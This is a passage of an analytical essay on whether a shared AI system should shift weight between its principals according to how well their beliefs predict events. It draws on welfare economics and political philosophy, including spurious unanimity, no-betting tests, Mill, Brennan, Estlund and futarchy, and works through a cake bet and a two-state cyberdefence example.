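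In defence of the shift, Filan said that people with different beliefs trade on the stock market every day, and that the market is stable and faces no great revolt. Critch, a former algorithmic trader, replied by citing Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against the wealth of the top 1%. He was also wary of inferring consent from silence. If someone tells a room of 30 people that everyone is clearly happy to meet at 6 a.m., the objectors may keep quiet because each thinks they are alone. He could imagine a future in which people have a right to informed trade, though both men recognised that providing the information would take a lot of work.

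Filan also pointed out that investors who know little can buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market. A principal could do something similar by adopting the weighted average of the other principals' world-models as its own, and its weight would then never change. But the system would also use that world-model to judge what was good for the principal, so this protection suits only a group that trusts the others' forecasts.

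A reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, called the work "conceptually genius" in some sense, but thought that human principals would not agree to insist on Pareto optimality here or feel good about it. The reviewer wrote that, in practice, people often prefer a fair arrangement that is not Pareto optimal to a Pareto-optimal one that unfairly favours the other party. The authors' response did not change the reviewer's mind.

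The reviewer cited no experiments for this claim. The claim also fits the end of the arrangement better than the beginning, because each party values the cake bet at 27 when they sign, so it favours neither. People who dislike unfair deals might sign this one and object only after they had lost.

### Consent based on a false belief

The podcast example suggests an objection to the whole defence, which is that the losing group agreed only because it was wrong about the world, so its agreement should not bind it. That reasoning would void almost every bet, since people rarely make bets they expect to lose. A defender can also distinguish disagreement from concealment. In the podcast example, Filan knows something relevant and Critch doesn't know that Filan knows it, but Alice knows what Bob believes about the cake and still disagrees. The theorem assumes common knowledge of this kind, so it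 doesn't cover the podcast example.

However, real negotiations will often look more like the podcast if Critch is right about what usually causes lasting disagreements. He wants groups that govern powerful AI to have ways of sharing what they know, and the consent defence is much stronger when they have done so.

Fleurbaey raises the objection even where nobody hides anything. He imagines an evaluator who knows everything, including how each gamble will end. This evaluator would judge that future losers who take risks are acting against their true interests, unless they enjoy risk so much that they regret nothing afterwards. Often a real evaluator can reach the same verdict without knowing who will lose. Before anyone sees the cake, it is certain that the bet will leave one person with 30 and the other with 0, when both could have had 20. Economists who have developed this idea call such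 agreement spurious unanimity and deny that it counts as a reason for the plan.

Changing how the groups bargain would not remove the difficulty, because their gains would still depend on the beliefs that the objection calls into question. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, another forum post, treats Critch's shifting weights as payments between principals and suggests having them bargain from a baseline of what each would get without a trade. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard method, picks the option with the largest product of gains over the baseline. If the baseline is an even split of the cake, this method picks the bet, from which each person expects to gain 7.

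### People who never agreed

Critch's neighbour did not agree to the podcast, and the coastal state's future citizens will not have agreed to the bet. Robert Nozick held that free exchange from a just starting point preserves justice. Butt notes Cohen's related objection that the resulting inequalities can affect third parties who took no part in the exchange.

A defender can answer that states regularly bind their successors through treaties and debts, and that later citizens also inherit the deal's benefits, including the prevention of any arms race. This is a good answer to the complaint that they inherit a burden, but a weaker defense of how the rule treats them. Suppose a new coastal government studies the record and adopts the inland state's forecasts. The rule still scores the prior that the founders signed with, and the system still uses that prior to decide what is good for the coast.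 The new government can therefore lose influence because of forecasts it didn't make and doesn't believe.

The states could let each new government submit a new prior. But the policy would then generally stop being Pareto optimal by the founders' beliefs, so the founders would have had to give up part of the gain that led them to sign. Of the objections to the consent defence, this seems the hardest to answer for a system meant to last for generations.

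### A bet that never ends

Dworkin wrote of an "isolated" risk, but a shared system keeps settling bets for as long as it runs. Repetition makes this bet look safer to both sides. If each attack has a three-in-four chance of hitting a port, as the coastal state believes, the chance of at least as many grid attacks as port attacks after 100 months is less than one in ten million. The inland state is just as confident that grid attacks will outnumber port attacks. So each state expects a value of almost 10 from the following month, although the system can give 10 to only one of them.

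Demski (2018) defends the shift in *Complete Class*, a forum post on the foundations of decision theory. He describes principals under Critch's rule as betting their voting stake instead of money, which he calls "rather harsh" compared with the systems of government people would want. But he suggests that people who feel this way would not bet everything away, and would want to look after those who did. In the cake example, Alice and Bob would choose to share if going without cake were worth less than −70 to each of them, instead of 0. That works because Alice gives herself a 10% chance of losing. The coastal state, however, sees so little chance of being behind after 100 attacks that even a loss of a million points would not deter it from betting on the following month.

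Doubt about its own world-model would protect the coastal state better than fear of losing. If the two states had started with equal weights and the coastal state had given the inland state's world-model a 10% chance of being right, its weight could never have fallen below a tenth of the inland state's. This is because it would have assigned every outcome at least a tenth of the probability the inland state did. A defender can fairly say that a group which loses nearly all its weight must have given its partner's view almost no chance. Even so, with only 1/11 of the total weight, the coastal state would get none of the spare capacity.

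In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether people with unusual preferences and "crazy beliefs" would eventually have their preferences ignored. Demski said they would, and that this might be too harsh. He then gave what he called the "libertarian" argument for allowing it. He argued that no one has the standing to stop someone betting away all their credit, that people would look for ways around a rule against it, and that giving free credit to those who had run out would weaken everyone's incentive to bet sensibly. The point about incentives applies mainly before the groups sign, since the rule they agree to ignores later changes of mind.

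Demski also took seriously an argument on the other side, that someone who gets no cooperation from the system has no reason to cooperate in return. Critch and Russell's own case for the bet depends on the principals being willing to uphold the contract after they know who has won. Having signed gives the coastal state a moral reason to uphold it, but perhaps a weaker one than the signature suggests, because each state was almost certain that the loss it promised to accept would fall on the other.

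## The case that agreement based on conflicting beliefs does not count

When the two states signed the deal, each expected to gain from it and expected the other to lose. They both wanted it because they disagreed about who would gain. Many welfare economists, who study what makes one outcome better than another for a whole society, think this kind of agreement is poor evidence that a deal benefits the people who make it.

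*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades. In one, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas, the other has the opposite taste, and they swap. In the other, two people each have a dollar. One thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, the other thinks the chance is one third, and they bet their dollars on it. The same equations describe both trades, and all four people are glad to trade. But the swap leaves each person with two of the fruit they prefer, while the bet leaves one person with two dollars and the other with none. Gilboa and colleagues explain the difference by saying that "tastes cannot be wrong". Beliefs can be wrong, and the chance of expensive oil can't be both two thirds and one third.

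None of this depends on anyone being foolish. Like Critch and Russell, Gilboa and colleagues assume ideal reasoners.

### Spurious unanimity

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country with traditional crafts and farming, across a river from a neighbour that is modernising fast. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the people want one. Some citizens consider their way of life backward, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring enough goods and people to sweep that way of life away. The others love their way of life, and want the bridge because they expect a small amount of traffic that will make it a little more comfortable. Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to build the bridge. He named this kind of agreement *spurious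 unanimity*, which exists only because differences in beliefs and differences in values cancel out.

He argues that an outsider deciding on other people's behalf needs a reason to favour one option. A bare preference isn't enough, since people can prefer to keep smoking when stopping would be better for them. The outsider therefore has to look at people's reasons, and here the reasons conflict. If the first group is right about the traffic, the second group should oppose the bridge. The outsider might still support it, but only by taking a side. Likewise, in the cake bet, if Alice is right about the colour, Bob should refuse.

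Mongin also shows that such cases are common. If two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and their probabilities differ at all, there are infinitely many plans that both would support for opposite reasons. This assumes that events can be divided as finely as necessary. A system that searches for plans all its principals would welcome in advance is therefore likely to find many that they support for opposite reasons.

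However, Mongin does not reject the consent argument, because he separates what people prefer from what they decide. Voters can unanimously but tactically elect a president whom some of them like least, and the president is still legitimately elected. He thinks spurious unanimity probably causes some trouble for the principle that political decisions should come from the people, but not enough to overturn it. The two states may therefore have had every right to make their deal, even though the fact that both wanted it does not show that it was efficient or good for them.

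### Mongin's impossibility result

Mongin had also proved, in 1995, a general version of the result that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people differ in both beliefs and values. He required the decider to respect unanimous preferences and to follow the same axioms of rational choice as the individuals, which means acting on one set of probabilities and one utility function. Suppose that people's beliefs and values differ enough to produce spurious unanimity. If the decider has to respect unanimity only when everyone strictly prefers the same option, it must adopt one individual's probabilities or one individual's utility function unchanged. If it must also respect unanimity when some people are indifferent, no such decider can exist.

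Critch and Russell avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping the first requirement. Their robot ranks giving the cake to Alice above giving it to Bob when the cake is red, and reverses the ranking when it is green, although the colour doesn't affect how much either person wants the cake. A decider with a single utility function for outcomes could not do that. Mongin reports that most writers on the theorem instead drop the second requirement and accept that the decider will sometimes overrule a preference that everyone shares. Spurious unanimity gives them a separate reason to do so, which does not depend on how rational the decider has to be.

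### A duel and a narrower principle

If the decider may overrule some shared preferences, someone has to specify which ones. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) begins with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. With these values, a man wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six, so both will fight if each puts his own chance at 85%. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4, compared with 0 if they don't fight.

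The *restricted Pareto condition* that Gilboa and colleagues propose applies only where beliefs agree. Take two options for which everyone assigns the same probability to every outcome. If every individual is indifferent between those options, the decider must be indifferent too. The condition does not cover the duel, since the men disagree about who will win. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a decider satisfies it exactly when

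u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ and p₀ = b₁p₁ + … + bₙpₙ,

where u₀ and p₀ are the decider's utility function and probabilities, the other u's and p's belong to the individuals, and the b's add up to 1. Further conditions make all the coefficients positive. So the impossibility disappears, and beliefs and interests get separate sets of weights. It is a surprising amount to get from a condition that is silent whenever people disagree about the odds.

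Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel shouldn't take place. Their motive was also political, because they worried that a ruling party could use the impossibility theorem as an excuse for ignoring minorities, which they thought wrong and destabilising.

### The no-betting test

The restricted condition suits a decider that must rank every option. The 2013 paper on betting offers a test for one proposed change at a time. A change from plan g to plan f passes if it meets two conditions for every person i whom it affects:

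- Eᵢ[uᵢ(f)] > Eᵢ[uᵢ(g)], where Eᵢ is an expectation based on that person's own beliefs; and
- E₀[uᵢ(f)] > E₀[uᵢ(g)], where E₀ is based on one set of probabilities that is the same for all of them.

Everyone must want the change, and there must be some single belief, even one nobody holds, on which everyone would still want it. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this with a computer scientist who gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. An investor who gives it only a 30% chance puts up the $1 million it needs in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. The deal passes this test despite their disagreement, because both would want it if they agreed on either 30% or 90%.

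The cake bet fails the second condition because no shared belief supports it. Alice gains only if red is more than two-thirds likely, and Bob only if red is less than one-third likely. The bet also lowers their total utility from 40 to 30 whatever the colour. This alone shows that it fails, because Gilboa and colleagues proved that a change fails the second condition exactly when some weighted average of the affected people's utilities does not rise in any possible state of the world. They also proved that no pure bet can meet the condition if the bettors start from a riskless position and don't enjoy risk.

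The states' deal fails for the same reason. In the second month, the coastal state does better than an even split only if a port attack is more than 60% likely, and the inland state only if it is less than 40% likely. Their combined score falls from 12 to 10.

Stakeholders would agree to some shifts of influence even if they shared the same beliefs. Suppose half a cake were worth only 12 to Alice and Bob, perhaps because each needs a whole one for a party. Then both would want the bet at any shared probability between 40% and 60%. One of them would still get nothing, but an even split would now waste more than the bet, and they could do as well by tossing a coin.

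The test leaves the bet and sharing unranked. The bet fails, but sharing doesn't pass as an improvement on it either, because Alice and Bob both prefer the bet by their own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the test also has a loophole. If someone adds a far-fetched possibility in which the bet brings everyone eternal bliss, a shared belief in that possibility will support the bet. Allowing only beliefs that lie between those of the parties would close the loophole. Gilboa and colleagues chose not to add this restriction because, once it is clear that one party is wrong, all of them might be.

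### Criteria that condemn the bet

Some economists go further and rank the bet below sharing. In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) tell the story of two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who bet $100 on whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe was 90% sure that it did, and Bob was 90% sure that it did not. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to pay $50 for a new one. Each expected to make $35, but together they would lose $50 whoever won.

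Brunnermeier and colleagues call one outcome *belief-neutral superior* to another if total welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. They normally count any weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable. By this standard, sharing the cake is superior to betting on it, because total welfare is 40 rather than 30 under every belief.

Adding up utilities assumes that Alice's 20 and Bob's 20 are comparable, which critics could dispute. Another version avoids this assumption. It calls an outcome *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under each reasonable belief, some alternative would be better for one party and no worse for the other. If the cake is 90% likely to be red, as Alice believes, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. A lottery that has an 85% chance of giving Alice the whole cake, and otherwise splits it, is worth 28.5 to her and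 the same 3 to Bob. For every belief between Alice's and Bob's, a similar lottery beats the bet.

The premise of these criteria does not fit Critch and Russell's model well. Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the planner knows some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and they set aside people who simply start from different priors, as Critch and Russell's principals do. To condemn a real agreement on these grounds, a critic would have to show that at least one state had mishandled its evidence. Critch's experience that lasting disagreements usually involve some hidden confusion makes this plausible but does not prove it in any particular case.

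*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion about financial markets without assuming bias. It proves that if two traders disagree about the probability of any event, every division of goods that is efficient by their own beliefs and leaves both with something is inefficient by the true probabilities, whatever those are. Blume and his coauthor Easley had earlier shown how markets drive out the worse forecaster, and here they treat that result as a reason for restricting trade.

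Blume and colleagues simulated markets with two kinds of trader, whose incomes rise and fall in opposite directions. The traders' beliefs about the chance of a good year, and the true chance, can be anywhere from 45% to 55%. The researchers judged each set of market rules by how the worst-off trader fared in the worst case. Allowing people only to save and borrow, with no bets on particular events, beat unrestricted trading by the equivalent of a permanent 22% rise in consumption. Allowing all trades but tightly limiting borrowing did nearly as well, with a gain of 20%. But when the true chance was 50% and beliefs were within one percentage point of it, unrestricted trading was better, because people also use these markets to insure themselves.

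A worst-case standard naturally favours restrictions, and the figures come from a stylised economy. Blume and colleagues concede that they see no compelling way to judge welfare when beliefs differ. In one of their examples, two traders put the chance of an event at 60% and 40%. An even split is better for both than betting only if the true chance is between about 45% and 55%. Outside that range, the trader whose belief is closer to the truth does better by betting. A ban on betting therefore makes everyone better off only when no one's belief is much closer to the truth than anyone else's.

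### Fixed weights and shared beliefs

For a shared AI system, the natural alternative is to keep the weights on interests fixed and let evidence change only a common set of beliefs. With two principals, the system would choose whatever maximises

a₁E[U₁] + a₂E[U₂],

where a₁ and a₂ never change and both expectations use the same probabilities. The principals could start the common beliefs as an agreed mixture of their priors, which the system would then update by Bayes' rule.

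Suppose the two states start with an equal mixture. After three attacks on power grids, the inland state's world-model outweighs the coastal state's by 27 to 1, just as under Critch and Russell's rule, and the system estimates about a 73% chance that the next attack will hit a grid. But the ratio now applies only to forecasts, so an even split of the spare capacity is still the best choice and the coastal state keeps its half. The coastal state is also better protected, because in the idle hour that only it cares about, the system now guards its grids, whereas Critch and Russell's system would have kept guarding its ports. However, both states give up what they expected to gain from the bet.

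The mixture needs care, because people's forecasts may not reveal what they know. Mongin gives an example with an urn that holds mostly black balls, where, say, one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each puts the chance that they drew an even number of white balls at 10%. Any average of their forecasts is also 10%. But an observer who knows how they reason can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same difficulty for the restricted Pareto condition, which can commit a decider to a shared preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. The system should therefore collect the states' evidence as well as their forecasts.

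Agreeing on common beliefs is harder than it looks. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies a planner who adds up people's utilities but worries that all their beliefs may be distorted. The planner can mix the beliefs but always ends up adopting one person's, because a mixture would have to change with the policy under consideration, which makes it fragile. Mudekereza shows that mixing becomes possible if people's tastes differ, some of them share at least one belief, and the shape of their uncertainty meets certain conditions. A very cautious designer might therefore hand all the forecasting to one state, although the other state's interests would keep their weight.

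A group can also be unsure of the odds and hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes an earlier theorem for this case. If at least one set of probabilities is plausible to everybody, a decider can give weight to everyone's interests and still respect every preference they all hold with confidence.

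But Kurata and Nakamura also show that spurious unanimity can return when people share the same range of probabilities. In their example, two politicians consider a reform that will bring one of them a gain of 30 and the other a loss of 70, depending on events. Both think the chance that the first politician will gain is somewhere between 20% and 80%. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good for them, because each would expect to gain from the reform at some probability in that range. Yet the reform leaves them 40 worse off in total whatever happens. They prove that a decider who always respects this kind of shared hesitation must ignore some people's interests, unless everyone holds the same single set of probabilities. An AI system should not treat its principals' reluctance to reject a plan as support for it.

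### Is this paternalism?

Overruling a deal that both parties want looks paternalistic, and Brunnermeier and colleagues accept the word. They call their version "collective paternalism" because it applies only when people trade on a disagreement, not when one person makes a risky investment alone. They defend it by arguing that each party expects the bet to harm the other. Alice expects to gain 7 and expects Bob to lose 17. Someone who thinks people should be free to act unless they harm others would then have a reason to object to the bet.

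The weakness of this defence is that Bob agreed to the bet and doesn't think it will harm him. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe the harm as an externality, the economists' term for a cost that falls on someone else. They admit in a footnote that one of the three disagrees with this use of the word.

The charge of paternalism is weaker when the parties act for other people. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, and would be troubled to see two pension funds make a trade that failed their test. A government that stakes the safety of its citizens' networks is in much the same position. Two sovereign states also have no regulator above them, so a rule against bets would bind them only if they adopted it themselves, as people do when they ask a casino to refuse them entry.

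### Whose belief should the system use?

For the cake, the system doesn't need to know the right probability, because sharing gives a higher total whatever it is. But a security system needs a forecast to decide whether to guard ports or grids. Welfare economists give little help with this. A working-paper version of *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle* (Mongin, 2005) discusses the *ex post* school, which respects shared preferences about final outcomes but not about uncertain prospects. Mongin notes that its members never say how the decider should form its own probabilities. The states would have to negotiate the starting mixture, and each would have an incentive to push for its own world-model, because the forecast determines which of its networks get protection.

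Separating beliefs from interests also assumes that people can tell them apart. Mongin reports a criticism of the ex post school that he finds powerful, which is that no outcome is really final. The coastal state's wish to protect its ports may depend on a belief that trade will keep passing through them. The system will respect that wish permanently if it treats it as an interest, but evidence could overturn the wish if the system treats it as a forecast. Whoever writes the utility functions makes that choice, and a state that expects to lose the argument about forecasts has a reason to present its beliefs as values.

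Mongin takes the objection further than most economists would. He describes a version of the bridge in which everyone knows that it will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other group wants only the second, but each wants its own effect enough to accept both. Mongin thinks this agreement doesn't bind an outsider either. On that view, many ordinary political compromises would be suspect, since parties often support the same law for opposite reasons. Gilboa and colleagues' position is easier to defend because they object only where somebody must be mistaken.

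### Groups that refuse to join

The practical objection is that groups may reject a system that won't settle their bets. Suppose Alice and Bob will race for the cake if they can't agree. Both accept that the race has a 10% chance of destroying the cake, and each is 80% sure of winning if it survives. Racing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 30 = 21.6 to each. Sharing is worth only 20, so they will refuse to share, but both would accept the bet on the colour, which each values at 27.

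In this case the no-betting test supports the bet, because the alternative is now the race. If both parties thought the two colours were equally likely and they had equal chances of winning the race, the bet would be worth 15 to each of them and the race 13.5. A designer who rejected the bet because sharing is better would get the race, the worst of the three options. So the objection to spurious unanimity counts against bet-settling only where the parties would accept fixed weights instead.

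Whether Alice and Bob would share or race depends partly on conflicting beliefs, since they can't both have an 80% chance of winning. If they compared evidence before negotiating and both lowered their estimates to below about 74%, they would both rather share.

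## Whether better predictors should have a larger say

If the two states' agreement does not settle whether the shift is fair, the inland state could appeal to its record. It predicted the attacks better, and people usually want those with good judgment to make important decisions. Philosophers call government by those who know more *epistocracy*. Its defenders argue that people subject to power need it to be used well. Many of its opponents argue that each person has a claim to a say as an equal, whatever they know. Both sides were writing about citizens and governments, so their arguments apply to an AI system's principals only by analogy.

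### Mill's extra votes

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nearly every adult in Britain should have a vote and that the better educated should have several. When two people with a shared interest in some business disagree about it, one has to give way, and Mill thought it worse for the person with better judgement to yield. He admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but believed a state could roughly make that distinction between large groups. He rejected wealth as a test because it depends so much on luck. He proposed using a person's occupation for the time being, if they had worked in it for about three years, and a voluntary exam that would let even the poorest citizen earn the extra votes.

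Mill attached three conditions to giving some people extra votes. Those with fewer votes had to be able to understand the reason and see that it was just. Nobody should lose their voice completely, because anyone would rightly resent "being made a nobody". And the people with extra votes must never outweigh the rest of the community. Bet-settling breaks this last condition if there are only two principals, since any inequality lets one outweigh the other.

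In another respect, Critch and Russell's rule fits well with Mill's view that a wiser person should not overrule someone in a matter that concerns only the person overruled. When the security system has an idle hour that only the coastal state cares about, it follows that state's own forecast, however bad. The alternative with fixed weights and shared beliefs would overrule that forecast.

Mill gave even the ignorant a vote, which is hard to explain if votes exist only to produce good policy, since some would then be worthless or harmful. Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, compares such votes to advice he might email to the manager of Manchester United, who would rightly ignore it. Turner argues that votes have two functions in Mill's theory. They influence policy, which takes competence, so better judges get more votes. They also inform parliament of each voter's interests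 and point of view, on which that voter is the best authority, so everyone gets at least one.

A principal likewise gives the AI system a world-model and a utility function. The inland state may understand the enemy better, but it may not know how much a closed port harms the coast.

### Brennan's competence principle

Jason Brennan, a political philosopher, would go further than Mill and take the vote away from some people. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) begins with juries. Suppose a jury convicts someone without paying attention to the trial, or because it believes a bizarre conspiracy theory, or because the defendant is a Muslim. Brennan argues that the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict and the state has no right to enforce it, even if the same jury decided all its other cases well.

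He generalises this into a *competence principle*, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, on the basis of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. Voters choose the rulers who use that force, including for children and people who voted the other way. Brennan therefore thinks citizens have a right to competent fellow voters. He suggests an exam for voters on basic social science and the candidates.

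The principle supports bet-settling less than it first appears to. Brennan judges a decision by how people reach it, not by whether it turns out to be correct. In one of his examples, a doctor prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor spells out with alphabet soup, and wrongs the patient even if the drug is the right one. By this standard, an inland state that guessed well has disqualified itself, while a coastal state that studied its evidence carefully has not, even if it missed three attacks.

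Brennan also proposes a pass mark, and people who fail can study and try again. Under bet-settling, however, a slightly worse forecaster typically keeps losing weight for as long as the system runs, and the rule keeps scoring the prior that forecaster held when signing the agreement.

### The best weights for a vote

Mill wrote in the same book that the exact number of extra votes was not very important, provided it was not arbitrary. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out exact weights for a group whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it. The group has to choose between two options, and only one is right. Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir (2008), in *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules*, restate the result. The method most likely to find the right option is a weighted majority vote in which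 each member's weight is

w = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the member's chance of being right.

Bayes' rule gives the weight each voter should get. Suppose two options start out equally likely. A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds on their option by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the voters make their mistakes independently, the group can multiply these factors or add their logarithms. The natural log of 9 is about 2.20 and that of 1.5 is about 0.41, so the 90% voter gets about 5.4 times the weight of the 60% voter, while someone who is right only half the time gets no weight. The 90% voter therefore outweighs five 60% voters who all disagree, but not six.

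Weighting votes can make a large difference to a group's accuracy. If one member is right 90% of the time and six are right 60% of the time, a simple majority vote is right 79% of the time and a weighted vote 90.1% of the time, which is hardly better than asking the best member alone. Weaker judges are more useful when the gap in accuracy is smaller. A simple majority vote of one judge who is right 80% of the time and two who are right 70% of the time is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than any of them alone.

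These weights depend only on ability, so a voter who is right 90% of the time has 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, whether they have made ten decisions or ten thousand. In contrast, under bet-settling in a shared AI system, the better predictor's advantage compounds with every event.

The theorem assumes that the group knows how good each member is and that the members err independently. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, people's mistakes tend to have common causes, such as misleading evidence that they have all seen. If the two states buy intelligence from the same company, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

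The assumption of a shared goal matters most. Both states want to know whether the next attack will hit a port or a power grid, so the formula can combine their answers. But suppose they vote on which of them should get the spare capacity. The inland state will vote for itself whatever the facts are. Its vote is equally likely whichever answer is right, so it multiplies the odds by 1, and its weight is the logarithm of 1, which is zero. Used correctly, the formula gives no weight to any vote that only expresses the voter's interests.

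With only two voters, a vote weighted by accuracy always follows the more accurate one. If the inland state were right 61% of the time and the coastal state 60%, the inland state would win every disagreement. That is reasonable for forecasts, but using the same vote to divide the spare capacity would be harsh, because the coastal state would never get any.

A state's success at predicting cyberattacks is poor evidence that it is a good judge of fairness, particularly when it stands to gain from the judgment. Its forecasting record is therefore little reason to give it a larger say in how to divide the capacity, even if there is a fair way to divide it and good judges of fairness should have more weight in finding it. The encyclopedia entry notes that such right answers could exist even if they depend on what a society already accepts.

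### Hanson's futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson designed futarchy, a form of government that rewards good forecasters without giving them more votes. In *Futarchy*, he describes a system in which people "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare that can later be used to settle bets, perhaps starting with GDP and adding happiness, inequality and the environment. Speculators then bet on how high welfare will be if a proposed policy passes and how high if it doesn't. Bets about the option not chosen are called off. If the market clearly estimates that the policy would increase welfare, the policy becomes law.

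Hanson would not simply put the experts in charge, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the relevant experts. In a market, people who know they lack expertise stay out, and those who wrongly think they have it eventually lose their money. They then lose their say about what will work, but they can still vote on what the government should aim for.

Hanson supports futarchy with cases in which markets forecast well. Racetrack odds beat the experts' predictions, orange juice futures beat government weather forecasts, and a betting market beat Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales. These are good reasons to trust markets as forecasters but weak evidence about how futarchy would govern, and nobody had tried it when he wrote.

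The two states could adopt something similar by agreeing to maximise the sum of their monthly scores and letting traders predict how best to do it. An even split of the spare capacity gives the highest total, so the system would keep that split no matter how badly the coastal state bet. The traders' forecasts would determine only things like whether to guard ports or grids. The coastal state could lose all the money it staked without losing any weight in the sum.

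It might then have less money for its own defences, so beliefs and interests would not be perfectly separated. The states would also need to agree on the measure. Hanson leaves that to elected representatives, but two sovereign states have no common electorate.

### Expertise does not make anyone boss

Opponents of epistocracy sometimes deny that political expertise exists. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that this makes it hard to understand how people criticise politicians or choose between candidates. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better, but denies that this gives them authority. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he replied to the economist Bryan Caplan, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Some further principle has to connect knowing best with having the right to decide.

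Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), argues that political authority needs a justification to which nobody has a *qualified* (roughly, reasonable) objection. He deliberately leaves the standard open. A mistaken objection can qualify, but not a crazy or vicious one. For example, nobody can reject a government for failing to make them king. This requirement is weaker than individual consent, and Mill hinted at something similar when he said that people with fewer votes must be able to see the justice of the arrangement.

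Estlund then applies the requirement to Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. He accepts that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely, other things being equal. But it doesn't follow that a country would do better under Mill's proposal, because educated citizens may share other traits that make their judgement worse. If they are mostly rich, white or male, the state could give the extra votes only to a sample of them that is representative of the population. A doubter might still suspect that the sample contained a higher proportion of racists than the general population, and nobody could check this in practice.

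Another doubter might suspect a bias that nobody had yet thought of. Estlund imagines that educated people are, for complicated reasons, more sexually frustrated and govern like puritans as a result. He thinks such suspicions are reasonable, given how privileged electorates have behaved. If they are, they defeat the justification whether or not they are true.

A forecasting record is harder to dispute than a degree. Both states can see whether an attack hit a port, and the system scores their forecasts directly instead of inferring ability from education. How much the record measures is a separate question. Hidden biases therefore matter less if the record affects only whose forecasts the system trusts, but more if it affects whose interests the system serves. The inland state might be good at predicting attacks because its security services dominate its government, and those services might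 care too little about privacy or civilian shipping. The coastal state could not prove this, but it would not be unreasonable to worry about it.

Estlund's argument doesn't establish that weights should be equal, so anyone who wants equal weights has to defend them on other grounds. The argument also blocks the claim that a disadvantaged group deserves more power because it has special insight, since that group may have hidden biases too. Estlund suspects equal voting is the wrong ideal, and doubts he would object to a Rhode Islander having more power over the make-up of Congress than a New Yorker.

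### A say as an equal

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases equal votes on what he calls *public equality*. *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (Christiano 2015) argues that because people disagree about justice and their limited experience biases them, a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. Citizens who think a law is unfair can still see that they had the same vote as everyone else. Christiano objects to extra votes for the competent because people will disagree along partisan lines about who is competent, and those who end up with less power will have good reason to think that others consider their interests less important.

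Under Critch and Russell's rule, each missed forecast directly lowers the weight on the coastal state's interests, so the state doesn't have to infer that its interests count for less. Christiano's objection would be much weaker if the system responded only by no longer relying on the state's forecasts. The states could agree on a test of forecasts more easily than citizens could agree on a test of political wisdom, and failing it would not reduce the weight on the coastal state's interests.

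Niko Kolodny puts the objection in terms of social hierarchy in *Rule Over None II* (2014). On his view, people have a complaint when they are subordinate to someone who has power or authority over them that they do not have in return. Democracy addresses this complaint by giving citizens an equal opportunity to influence political decisions.

Kolodny's complaint fits a shared AI system imperfectly, because neither state controls the system after signing and the inland state gives the coast no orders. But the coast would depend for its defence on a system that worked almost entirely for its neighbour. If the inland state could use that dependence to get its way in, say, a trade dispute, the complaint would apply fairly directly.

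Equality may also give people a reason to accept decisions that go against them. Viehoff (2014) argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that when everyone has an equal say in making a law, people who disobey it fail to respect the others' equality. A coastal state that lost a decision under equal weights would have this reason to accept it. If the state had 1/28 of the weight, its reason would have to come from its promise instead.

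### Groups of different sizes

These arguments concern people, but an AI system's principals may be states or companies. Giving each person an equal say often requires giving larger groups more say. Mill favoured representation in proportion to numbers, so that a larger group of voters would elect more members of parliament.

Suppose 9 million people live in the coastal state and 3 million in the inland state. If each person counts equally, the states' weights start at 3 to 1. After the first attack on a power grid, Critch and Russell's rule makes the weights 1 to 1, although each coastal citizen would then count for a third as much as an inland one. After three such attacks, the weights would be 1 to 9, and each coastal citizen would count for 1/27 as much.

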